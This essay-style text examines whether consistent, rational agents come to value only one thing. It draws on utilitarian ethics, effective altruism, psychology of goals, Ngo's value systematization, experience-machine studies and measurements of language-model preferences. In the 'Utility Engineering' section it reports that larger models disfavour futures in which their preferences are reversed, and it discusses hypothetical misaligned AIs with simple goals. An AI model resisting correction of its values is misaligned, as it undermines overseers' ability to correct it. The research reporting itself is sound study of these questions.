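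Railton could answer that all relationships are conditional. Friends drift apart when one moves away, and few people think a marriage is false because it would not survive cruelty. He says that a critic must show that Juan's particular conditions would destroy his relationship with Linda. But he admits that it probably matters what a commitment depends on, and on this point Cocking and Oakley's argument seems stronger. Linda could reasonably mind that Juan would leave her if a charity became more efficient, because that reason, unlike her becoming cruel, has nothing to do with her.

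Another reply is that a utilitarian can care directly about particular people, because concern for them can be part of his concern for the general good. *The Alienation Objection* calls this the subsumption strategy. Railton similarly argues that someone who values friendship for its own sake does not use her friends to obtain it, since her friendship consists of having these friends. This seems right, and it shows that someone can hold a general value without treating particular people as tools. But it doesn't explain why Juan should stay with Linda when he could bring about two equally good marriages between strangers by leaving her.

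Whether Railton's reply preserves plural values therefore depends on what Juan is trying to maximize. If it is happiness alone, Juan may experience his marriage as an end, but he has cultivated and kept that attitude as a means. Railton rejects this kind of utilitarianism in favor of a weighted sum of several goods, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty, so close relationships can count for their own sake. But each good has the same weight wherever it occurs, so Juan's own marriage counts for no more than anyone else's. To give it special weight, he would have to abandon impartiality, but he could still maximize expected utility and wouldn't need to justify his devotion by its effects on his character.

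### Effective altruism and the case for moderation

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Some members have argued that pursuing this goal without restraint is dangerous. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) writes that he used to think nobody could reasonably object to doing the most good possible, but has changed his mind. He argues that maximizing something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have chosen the right thing.

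Members of the movement can't be sure, because they have no reliable way to define or measure the good. Some think the future will be better the more people it contains, and others think nearly the opposite. If both groups pursued their goals without compromise, they would have to treat each other as enemies. Karnofsky also expects that someone who derived every action from one formula would tend to be a bad friend, a bad partner and a narrow thinker. He doubts that any formula can reproduce all the rules of thumb people use to be good in different ways.

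He thinks most members avoid these dangers in practice because they have mixed values like everyone else. They take a job with a worthwhile organization, give an unusual amount to carefully chosen charities, perhaps become vegan, and otherwise live much as they would have anyway.

A maximizer can reply that Karnofsky has described people who maximize badly, and that someone who did it well would see that honesty and friendship are useful for almost any goal. Karnofsky agrees that they usually are, but doubts this argument is convincing enough to keep everyone honest. If a fifth of the utilitarians in the movement decided that deceiving people was right, they could do a great deal of damage, and honesty might then become less worthwhile for the rest. So urging everyone to maximize a goal can serve it badly, even if the goal is correct. Karnofsky also thinks honesty is good in itself, and he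 would be uneasy about giving it up even if the argument for doing so seemed sound.

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought he had the danger backwards, since most people already feel strong pressure to be moderate. They want others to like them, they grew up with ordinary morality, and they enjoy a normal life. The commenter added that uncertainty about morality and the facts is also a reason for moderation. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify moderation for an expected utility maximizer, just as it didn't justify splitting money between two charities. She has a better reason if she suspects her formula has left something out. Keeping some time for her friends, even when that scores worse under the formula, then limits how much she can lose.

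Burnout is a simpler reason for moderation. Suppose that someone who works h hours a week for a cause can keep going for 80 − h years before she burns out. Her total work is proportional to

h(80 − h)

which is highest at h = 40. If she works 60 hours a week, she lasts 20 years instead of 40 and does a quarter less. The numbers are invented, but any maximizer who can burn out has a reason to rest. Her rest is purely instrumental, however. If a pill let her work for 40 years however many hours she did each week, the formula would tell her to take it and give up her evenings. If she would still want to see her friends after taking the pill, she was never seeing them only to avoid burnout.

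Greenberg and Ace think many effective altruists have other values of this kind but deny it. Some say they value only the total of happiness minus suffering. Greenberg and Ace ask such people to imagine letting someone they love suffer terribly in exchange for a 1% chance of preventing 101 strangers from suffering the same way. The gamble allows one case of suffering and prevents 1.01 on average, so a person who cared only about the total would take it. Greenberg and Ace doubt that anyone really values things this way, though they admit they can't prove it. Another sign of other values is that some effective altruists try hard to show that seeking the truth increases happiness, when it would be simpler to say that they value truth.

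The example is good evidence that people have other values, but not that they ought to act on them. A utilitarian could agree that she loves her sister more than a stranger and regard this as a bias. Greenberg and Ace answer that calling it a bias makes sense only if there are objective moral truths, which many effective altruists deny. Otherwise, they argue, it is unclear what it means to say that she should put total happiness before everything else she values. One commenter pointed out that philosophers have proposed several meanings. She might, for instance, endorse some of her values on reflection and not others.

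Greenberg and Ace also say that denying one's other values can lead to severe burnout. Greenberg has seen this happen quite a few times, but the two cite no study, and people who burn out may differ from other effective altruists in many ways. Greenberg and Ace predict that accepting several values would make effective altruists happier, and that most would still spend much of their time helping others. One commenter, a committed utilitarian, was already comfortable pursuing personal happiness because it reduces burnout. Both views lead to similar everyday choices, and they would lead to different ones only if something like the pill existed.

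Julia Wise, a longtime member of the movement, takes a more practical approach in *You have more than one goal, and that's fine* (2019). When she gives money to a friend's fundraiser, her goal is to support her friend, and she doesn't need to pretend that this is the best way to improve the world. The money comes from her personal spending, and she has a separate budget for giving as effectively as she can. This way, she doesn't have to compare every cup of coffee with a charitable donation. She still has to trade off her values when she decides how large each budget should be.

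### Shielding a goal from its rivals

In 2002 James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski reported six studies of how pursuing one goal affects a person's other goals. They typically used a word to bring one goal to mind, then measured how quickly people recognized words for their other goals. Thinking about a goal they were committed to made people's other goals harder to bring to mind, an effect the researchers called goal shielding. The effect was stronger for goals that served the same broader purpose and weaker for goals that would help with the first one. Shielding also helped people achieve the goal they were pursuing.

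We would expect this from a mind with limited attention. An ideal maximizer could keep all her goals in mind, so she would gain nothing by making some harder to think of. A real person may do better by forgetting about the oboe while she writes a report, so shielding could be one of the useful habits Railton describes. But taking slightly longer to recognize a word does not show that she values the oboe less or will neglect it after she finishes the report.

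People can be strongly devoted to one activity and still keep their other goals. In 2013 Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues compared two kinds of passion for an activity. A person with a harmonious passion chooses the activity freely and fits it in with the rest of her life, while someone with an obsessive passion feels compelled to pursue it even when it conflicts with other things. They linked only obsessive passion to the suppression of alternative goals. If strong devotion were enough to suppress other goals, both kinds of passion should have had this effect.

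Kruglanski and colleagues extended the idea to extremism in 2021. On their account, people are normally moderate because their needs restrain one another. Someone who wants to be thin also wants to eat and stay healthy, so she doesn't starve herself. When one need becomes dominant, the others no longer restrain it, and she may do things she would previously have ruled out. They apply this theory to extreme diets, extreme sports, addiction and political violence, but their paper does not directly test whether the same process causes all of them.

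In expected utility theory, when one need becomes dominant, the weights a person gives her goals may have changed. She might then be maximizing a new utility function, but maximizing the old one would not explain the change. Or her weights may be the same, and she may have stopped noticing the other things she cares about. To tell these apart, a researcher could remind her of a neglected goal and offer her a large gain in it for a small loss in the dominant one. If she accepts as soon as she thinks about it, the cause was probably limited attention. If she understands the offer and still refuses, the neglected goal has probably lost weight for her, at least for the moment. Reaction times alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because they don't show how much of one goal she would give up for another.

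## Whether reflection reduces many values to one

A person can also come to care about only one thing by thinking carefully about her values. She notices that they conflict, looks for a principle to settle the conflicts, and ends up caring only about that principle. If this happens to everyone who tries to be consistent, expected utility theory might lead to a single goal after all, because its axioms require consistency.

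### Turning several values into one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this process in *Value systematization* (2023), which defines it as an agent learning to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do the same with beliefs, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. An agent systematizing its values has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values it already has, much as a scientist has to balance simplicity against fitting the data.

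His clearest example is the move from ordinary morality to utilitarianism. Suppose a woman values honesty, fairness and kindness, each for its own sake. Sometimes they conflict, as when the truth would hurt a friend. She notices that honest, fair and kind acts usually make people better off, so she starts settling these conflicts by asking which act would do the most for everyone's welfare. She still has three values at this point. But if she comes to care about welfare alone, honesty becomes a means to it, and she will lie whenever a lie does more good.

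Most people find many of utilitarianism's conclusions hard to accept, so Ngo thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Others systematize only part of what they value. Someone with many separate worries about the harm people do to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist and still love music. Ngo also observes that people rarely feel a need to find the principle behind their taste in food, so morality may be a poor guide to what happens to values in general.

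He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which someone who cares about friendship in general comes to care mainly about particular friends. This can narrow a person's values as well. If she has brought all her values but one under a single principle, the remaining one may seem needlessly complicated, and she may drop it.

A commenter asked why anyone would replace several values with one. If a person values X, Y and Z for their own sake and finds a simpler W that generates them, she still cares about X, Y and Z. She might use W as a quick guide, but she would keep checking it against them. Similarly, someone who cares only about Alice and Bob but has to plan for a whole country might try to improve the economy, because that is usually good for Alice and Bob. She would have no reason to start valuing the economy for itself. The commenter suspects that people who do make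 this change have lost track of which was the means and which was the end.

Ngo replied that people's original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Many would pull a lever to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. They also say that it makes no moral difference whether you do something with a lever or with your hands. These judgements conflict, so Ngo seems right that something has to change, but the change could be small. As another commenter pointed out, a person can add an exception for the awkward case, much as chess players' rules become more detailed with experience. This makes the person's values both more consistent and more complicated.

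### Whether intelligence simplifies goals

In 2024 Ngo set out a deliberately simplified argument that very intelligent AI systems might end up with extremely simple goals. It concerns "squiggle maximizers", which would fill the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people, and are close relatives of the paperclip maximizer. The argument has four parts:

1. As a mind becomes more intelligent, it compresses its representations, explaining more with fewer and more general concepts.
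2. It compresses its goals as well as its beliefs.
3. The simplest possible goals resemble making squiggles.
4. Nothing stops the process before the mind's goals become that simple.

Ngo later qualified the claim about compression. He now says that intelligence makes knowledge more systematic, with a few basic ideas from which the rest would follow, but not necessarily smaller. For example, a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution keeps the facts she knows about animals and uses the theory to organize them. She could forget many of these facts and work them out again, but remembering them is faster.

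The main dispute is whether goals behave like beliefs. One critic imagined an AI whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. When it learns the concept of an even number, it can describe this goal more briefly, but its goal is still to choose one of the same five numbers.

Ngo answered that many goals can't be restated so neatly after someone learns more about the world. A man who wants to reach the edge of the earth, and then learns that the earth is round, can't translate his goal into better terms. He might decide to reach the poles instead, or to go into space. Even a goal about air becomes harder to define once he learns that air is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen, because he has to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts. If he settles every such case arbitrarily, his goal becomes very complicated, so he may prefer a simpler goal about gases. Ngo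 also argued that goals and beliefs aren't sharply distinct, since wanting something is much like believing it would be good.

This shows that learning can force a person to revise a goal, and that she may choose a simpler replacement, but not that she will keep doing so until only one goal is left. New knowledge is less likely to undermine most of what people value than a goal that involves the edge of the earth. A woman who learns chemistry can go on enjoying her friends' company without deciding which molecules it consists of. Learning also creates new goals. Another critic observed that a dog seems to have more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a person more complex goals than a dog, while a great mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Comparing species gives only indirect evidence about how one mind develops, but it hardly suggests that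 intelligence and simple goals go together.

The claim that squiggles are the simplest goal is also doubtful, because how simple a goal is depends on the concepts an agent already uses. Ngo expects even a superintelligent AI to think in concepts at many scales. For such a mind, maximizing power could be about as simple as maximizing a molecular pattern, and maximizing human flourishing might not be much more complicated.

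Finally, an agent has a reason to stop the process, since replacing its present goals would make it less likely to achieve them. Ngo thinks this makes squiggles in particular less likely, although he calls it an intuition. Even if intelligence doesn't simplify an agent's goals, the agent could still acquire other goals that people would hate. One participant in the discussion expected a misaligned AI to want worthless things, but thought they might be as elaborate as giant mechanical clocks, and that its goals could be far more complicated than human ones.

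### One criterion that produced many drives

Humans have many values that all came from one simple criterion. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why natural selection, which favours genes only for how many copies they leave, produced people who care about so much else. People love sugar, music and their children, and they enjoy sex while using contraception.

He thinks a creature that cared only about spreading its genes is possible in principle. If it knew that starving would prevent it from reproducing, it would eat for that reason, which answers the objection some people raise that it would starve without a separate desire for food. It would also investigate its surroundings because curious ancestors left more descendants. One terminal value can support many kinds of behaviour, as long as the creature knows enough about cause and effect.

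Evolution could not supply that knowledge. People have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, and no early animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it have young the next summer. So natural selection favored brains that found certain things rewarding, such as eating, nesting, helping siblings and forming alliances, because these had tended to go with reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, which required far less change than rebuilding the brain around a single goal.

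A mother who learns about evolution gains a simple explanation of why she loves her daughter. Ngo calls this systematizing beliefs, and evolutionary theory is one of his examples. But she has no reason to start valuing copies of her genes and treat her daughter as a means to them. Doing so would not make her more consistent either, because she can rank her daughter's happiness, a concert and a bar of chocolate in a way that satisfies all four axioms without giving her genes any weight.

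Yudkowsky's case against adopting evolution's criterion is convincing, but there may be other reasons to give up a drive. Someone who learns that she craves sugar because food was once scarce may decide that the craving isn't one of her values.

### Whether complex values would survive reflection

Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, considered the view that a person's real values are those she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state she reaches when she has adjusted her principles and her particular judgements until they agree. Evolution gave people many drives, but he suggested that most of these may be only habits of behaviour that people would discard after enough thought. In that case people might have simple values, even though they act as if their values were complex.

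One reply asked Wei Dai whether he would really give up boredom, or sympathy for others. He thought he might. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why he would dislike a future of endless repetition, he found an aversion to things that are too easy, and behind that perhaps only a wish to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge. In his view, a person needs a reason to turn an impulse into a preference, and having no reason to discard the impulse isn't enough.

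Another participant thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Very few of the values a creature could have are simple, and the human brain is full of accidental detail, so in their view that detail is as unlikely to add up to one simple principle as the air in a room is to gather in a corner. Wei Dai answered that some of the detail clearly doesn't matter, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, so we need a further argument to show that much of the rest does.

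Some values also tend to persist because people use them to decide which values to keep. A person who wants varied experiences, or wants her family to be safe, will probably take those wants into account. A commenter objected that beliefs can persist in the same way, and that this is no reason to hold them. But a belief can be false whether or not anyone wants to keep it, and it is less clear what would make a value mistaken if its owner still endorses it after careful thought.

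Even someone who reduced everything she values to happiness would still have to specify what counts as happiness in minds unlike ours, whether to maximize the total or the average, and how to compare worlds with infinitely many people. A utility function that included her answers might be long.

Wei Dai's strongest point is that reflection may lead people to different values. Someone who starts with a strong intuition that morality must be simple will probably discard whatever doesn't fit, while someone who starts out protective of her separate values will probably keep them. So reflection can reduce many values to one, but whether it does depends largely on how much a person cares about simplicity at the start, and the axioms don't require her to care about it.

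### Whether learning to be rational changes what people want

In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, XiXiDu worries that people who try to become more rational lose their original goals. XiXiDu is discussing Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. XiXiDu imagines a hunter who takes up rationality to become a better hunter and feed his tribe. He learns about utilitarianism and ends up wanting to eliminate poverty in a distant country. In another example, a person who used to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma learns game theory and starts to defect. XiXiDu asks whether game theory helped this person achieve a goal or deleted one.

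A commenter replied that the second person was merely confused. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get £3 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about her own money does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose she values each pound the other player gets as much as 80p of her own.

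| Other player's choice | Her utility if she cooperates | Her utility if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 0.8 · 3 = 5.4 | 5 + 0.8 · 0 = 5.0 |
| Defects | 0 + 0.8 · 5 = 4.0 | 1 + 0.8 · 1 = 1.8 |

She should cooperate in both cases. If a course in game theory leads her to defect, she has wrongly assumed that money is all she cares about, and a better course would correct that mistake.

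The same commenter thought that many of XiXiDu's other examples involve means rather than ends. A mathematician who wants to settle an abstract conjecture probably wants to solve an interesting puzzle or to win respect, and a hunter may hunt for much the same reasons. If so, new circumstances or beliefs can change what people do without changing what they value for its own sake.

This answer works well for the Prisoner's Dilemma but less well for the hunter. If he knew nothing of distant strangers and now cares about them for their own sake, his terminal values have changed. Alternatively, he may always have cared about anyone who was hungry and only learned that there were more such people. We can't tell which from the story. Either way, he doesn't necessarily have fewer values than before. Unless he stops caring about his tribe, he now wants to feed strangers as well.

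### Consistency without simplicity

Making values consistent usually means deciding how much of one to give up for another. Suppose a woman will trade an hour with friends for two hours of music, or an hour of music for two hours of learning, and would make either trade in reverse. These rates imply that an hour with friends is worth four hours of learning. But when offered a direct trade, she gives up an hour with friends for only three hours of learning, so a trader could run a money pump on her.

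She can fix this by changing any one of the three rates. She could decide that an hour with friends is worth four hours of learning, that it is worth an hour and a half of music, or that an hour of music is worth an hour and a half of learning. She would still have three values after any of these changes. She could also become consistent by no longer caring about music and learning, but that would be a far larger change than the problem requires.

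Someone with a thousand values could do the same. Her values form 499,500 pairs, and she could have a separate exchange rate for each. If her rates are constant and consistent, 999 of them are enough to fix all the others. Consistency therefore shortens the list of trade-offs she has to remember, but her utility function still has a thousand terms.

The malaria donor might remove a few of her values to save effort. A commenter on *Value systematization* suggested that an agent could delete a value that its other values always outweigh, and gave the example of a psychopath who would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public but always cares more about money and power. Since the thrill never affects what he does, he may as well train himself out of wanting it. This reasoning is sound only if the value will never affect a decision, and the donor can't assume that about her concern for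 literacy.

### Consistent preferences in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent the preferences of language models are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which state of the world they would prefer. One description was "You receive a pet parrot", and another was that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers presented the options in both orders and asked repeatedly, which gave them the probability that a model would choose x over y. They then looked for the utilities that best fitted the formula

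P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, which is 1/2 if the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other outcome's.

Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge gave more decisive answers, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. The utilities that higher-scoring models gave to lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more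 than 60% of the time.

These results are about consistency, which a model could have with one value or with hundreds. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have no circular preferences, and neither would the woman once she had made her exchange rates consistent.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, which they call "utility convergence". They suspect this happens because developers train the models on much of the same text. This convergence doesn't imply that each model is moving toward a single goal, since two people can come to agree about hundreds of things without either of them caring about fewer.

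Other results count against a collapse into one value. To see how models trade one good for another, the researchers asked about different quantities of each, and found that the curve U(N) = a ln N + b often fitted the answers very well. The earlier maximizer that divided 100 units between two values, instead of spending them all on one, also had logarithmic utility. The exchange rates were disturbing. GPT-4o, for example, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It still gave weight to both, though the way it weighed them was faulty. The researchers also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. The models' utilities were only moderately correlated with non-coercive power, and the larger models tended to assign lower utility to coercive power, so a simple desire for power doesn't explain their choices.

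The larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed. This finding fits Ngo's idea of conservatism better than a drift towards ever simpler goals, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that it doesn't show current models resist such changes.

It is unclear how much these results reveal about values. The researchers treat decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but a model that can answer only A or B can't indicate that two options are incomparable. Sartre's student would also have picked an option if forced to. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the model's choice shifted. The models were also mostly choosing between written descriptions, and these choices may not predict what they would do when carrying out a task. Mazeika and colleagues think the models have value systems of their own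 and are not just repeating opinions from their training data. But a model that had learned to imitate one consistent set of opinions might give very similar answers.

Researchers could test whether values collapse as models improve by measuring how many features of an outcome they need to predict a model's choices. If a single feature, such as power or the number of lives saved, predicted nearly all the choices of the most capable models but not those of weaker ones, that would be evidence of a collapse. A drop in circular preferences would not be, because it would also happen if the models kept all their values and only settled how to trade them off.

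## Whether people would choose pleasure alone

Someone who values only her own pleasure would have an obvious use for a device that produced it directly. One argument claims that expected utility theory commits everyone to using such a device:

1. Utility is pleasure, so a rational person maximizes her expected pleasure.
2. Stimulating her brain directly would give her more pleasure than anything else could.
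3. So a rational person would choose to spend her life connected to a stimulator.

The argument depends on its first premise. In modern expected utility theory, a utility function represents whatever a person prefers, so the argument applies only to people who already want only their own pleasure. Suppose ordinary life gives a woman 60 units of pleasure and the stimulator would give her 100. If her utility is p, the amount of pleasure, she should connect to the stimulator. If it is p + 50r, where r is 1 if she has real friends and 0 if she doesn't, she should refuse, because ordinary life with friends is worth 110 and the stimulator without them is worth 100.

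She may still accept the stimulator even if she cares about other things. If it gave her 1,000 units, it would be worth far more to her than the 50 she gets from having real friends. She would refuse at every level of pleasure only if pleasure's contribution to her utility leveled off. So we need to know whether people value anything besides pleasure, and how much pleasure it would take to make them give up the rest.

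### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The idea of wireheading comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that sent a brief current through the electrode. When the electrode was in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, rats spent most of their time pressing the lever, and they soon stopped if the researchers switched off the current. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press for food or for stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved. Larry Niven's science fiction later featured people addicted to such currents, and "wirehead" became the usual word for them.

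A few people have had similar electrodes. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleague Charles Moan described a man who stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they took the device away. Their experiment was an attempt to change his sexual orientation, which no ethics committee would allow today. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who at her worst stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene.

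These rats and people were not necessarily experiencing enormous pleasure. The button that one of Heath's earlier patients pressed most often made him irritable, and he apparently kept pressing it because it brought him close to a memory he couldn't recover. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that wanting something and liking it depend on partly different systems in the brain. He measures liking in rats by their facial expressions, since they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, will starve beside a pile of food, yet they still lick their lips if someone puts sugar in their mouths. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the opposite pattern in rats given electrical brain stimulation, which ate eagerly but didn't seem to like the food any more than before.

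In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) summarize this research by saying that no sensation is pleasant in itself, and that pleasure is a "gloss" added by certain small regions of the brain. They point out that a machine built to maximize human pleasure could therefore add as much gloss as possible to one convenient experience, such as lying still on the ground.

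So the rats' frantic pressing shows strong wanting but may involve little pleasure. This weakens the evidence for the second premise without refuting it, because a better-placed electrode might produce the pleasure too. The rats' behavior is also weak evidence about whether a person who understood the offer would accept it.

### Nozick's machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that can give a person any experience she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. While connected, she won't know that none of it is real. She chooses two years of experiences at a time in the original version, but enters for life in a version from 1989. Other people can use machines too, so she needn't stay out to help them. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect, and that this shows they care about more than how their lives feel from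 the inside.

Most people refuse to use the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 chose reality. But their reasons were not always Nozick's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused seemed to reject part of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Another 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing. Someone who refuses for these reasons may care only about pleasure but doubt that the machine would provide it. If we exclude the third who seemed to reject part of the story, about 44 of the 79 students still chose reality.

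However, we shouldn't discard all of them. Some students said they had responsibilities to other people, and philosophers in a later study by Guido Löhr said they couldn't ignore a husband or a son. The encyclopedia counts such answers as failures to follow the instructions, because Nozick's argument is usually about well-being, meaning what is good for the person herself, and he told readers to set other people's needs aside. That is fair if we want to know whether pleasure is the only thing that contributes to well-being. But the argument for wireheading is about everything a person wants. A man who stays out of the machine for his son's sake wants something besides his own pleasure, whether or not staying out is good for him.

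### People who are already in the machine

A more serious difficulty is that people tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks if you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave the choice to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were prisoners in a maximum security prison, and the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

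| Choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Whether to leave a machine for prison | 13% |
| Whether to leave a machine for an unspecified real life | 54% |
| Whether to leave a machine for wealth in Monaco | 50% |

The first row is from Weijers and the others are from De Brigard, so differences between the two samples may explain some of the gap. The 13% figure, which is sometimes cited alone as the result of the reversed experiment, comes from the prison version, where people had a strong reason to stay.

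The Monaco result is the most revealing because half the participants chose to stay, even though the artist's life is real and presumably very pleasant. If they valued pleasure or reality or both, nearly all of them should have left. De Brigard's explanation is that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have known, whether real or virtual. When he told another group that life outside would be nothing like the life they had experienced, 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith later asked a similar question of a more varied sample from two countries, with more emphasis on having to start again, and 71% stayed. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes the refusal to enter Nozick's machine to factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion.

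Weijers tried to remove the bias by changing the story in stages. Describing the machine more carefully reduced the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points, and asking what a stranger should do instead of what the reader should do reduced it by another 12. In the final version, the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. This change reduced the share by 12 more points, to 45%. Weijers concludes that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

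That conclusion seems right about well-being, but the evidence leans against the claim that people value only pleasure. Someone with many values might still enter the machine if it offered enough pleasure to outweigh the rest, as the woman with utility p + 50r would at 1,000 units. So the 55% who recommended it for the stranger may value other things too. But someone who values only pleasure, and accepts that the machine works, can't refuse it. Nearly half of Weijers's respondents rejected a life he had described as vastly more enjoyable, and 13 of De Brigard's 24 students chose to leave a familiar life for a real one they knew nothing about.

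Preferring a familiar life may not always be a bias, either. If a woman turns down Monaco because she would never see her friends again, she is giving up pleasure for the sake of particular people. Smith raised this possibility, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of workshop slides, reports an online test of it. One group of 140 people read that the machine would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% said that accepting was the best thing for them. A second group of 101 was told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever the participants decided, and 68% would accept. Since the machine's imitations would be at least as enjoyable as the real people, the difference suggests that many participants wanted the real people for more than the pleasure of their company. But losing everyone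 also makes ordinary life less pleasant, which could explain part of the difference.

Other philosophers have tried to isolate the preference for reality by making the pleasure equal. Suppose two lives feel exactly the same, but one is real and the other takes place in a machine. In an experiment by Richard Rowland, more than 90% of people said a stranger should choose the real one, but he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) criticizes this kind of case because choosing reality requires no loss of pleasure. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the real life, because she loses no pleasure and has a 1% chance of gaining something else. Her choice therefore doesn't show that she would give up any pleasure for reality.

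These machines all imitate a full life, whereas a wirehead gets only the pleasure. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that the share of people willing to accept rose from 29% for an experience machine to 53% for a pill that changed how they felt but left them in touch with the world. This could be because pills are more familiar, or because people mind losing contact with the world. Kelly Inglis described something much closer to wireheading, a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant high and no imitation of life. Only 5.3% of her participants, at a university in China, thought this was a good future that we should try to bring about. They may have been judging what would be right for everyone, or picturing something boring or disgusting, so we can't infer from this figure how many would refuse the machine for themselves.

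The forum post *Complexity based moral values* suggests that happiness from "wire, resistor, and battery" repels people because it is too simple. A commenter replied that people want happiness to come from specific things, which happen not to be simple. We are glad when a friend enjoys a painting, but we would be less glad if her happiness depended on an elaborate calculation about the cars she passed on the way to work. The reply seems right, and it fits a utility function with separate terms for art and friendship better than one with a single term for complexity.

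### Choices that people expect to make them less happy

Ordinary decisions can also involve choosing between happiness and something else. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, described such decisions to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows only six. Most participants said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier.

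The two answers matched 83% of the time, and the mismatches were systematic. The table shows the Cornell students' results for four of the ten scenarios, excluding students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option / second option | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep / more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest / a practical career | 35% | 3% |
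| A highly selective college / a more sociable one | 3% | 22% |
| An apple / an orange | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the fruit as a check because they thought only enjoyment would matter there. As they expected, few answers conflicted, and the conflicts went about equally in both directions. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the lopsided results in the other three rows.

Some of the difference may come from asking the same person both questions, which could encourage people to look for a contrast. When Benjamin and colleagues asked different people each question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they have to live with the results.

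To find out what else people wanted, the researchers asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, social status and sense of purpose. They supposed that a student's choices maximize a utility function

U(H(X), X)

where X stands for the other aspects and H is the student's own happiness, which may depend on them. A sense of purpose can then affect a choice by making her happier, or directly. If she cares only about happiness, changing X while keeping H the same should make no difference to her.

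With expected happiness held fixed, students were still more likely to choose an option that gave them a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. But happiness had by far the largest effect. Each extra point of happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for purpose and 0.08 each for control and family. Happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario, and adding all eleven other aspects raised this only to 41%.

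These figures suggest that people value several things and give their own happiness a great deal of weight, but the figures probably overstate the importance of pleasure. Benjamin and colleagues think the most plausible bias from aspects they didn't measure would exaggerate the effect of happiness. Happiness in these questions can also mean more than pleasure. In Denver, people's choices conflicted with their answers 17% of the time when the question was about happiness, but only 11% when it was about being satisfied with life, all things considered. The second question lets a person include her friends, her work and everything else she cares about, which would help explain why her answer comes closer to her choice.

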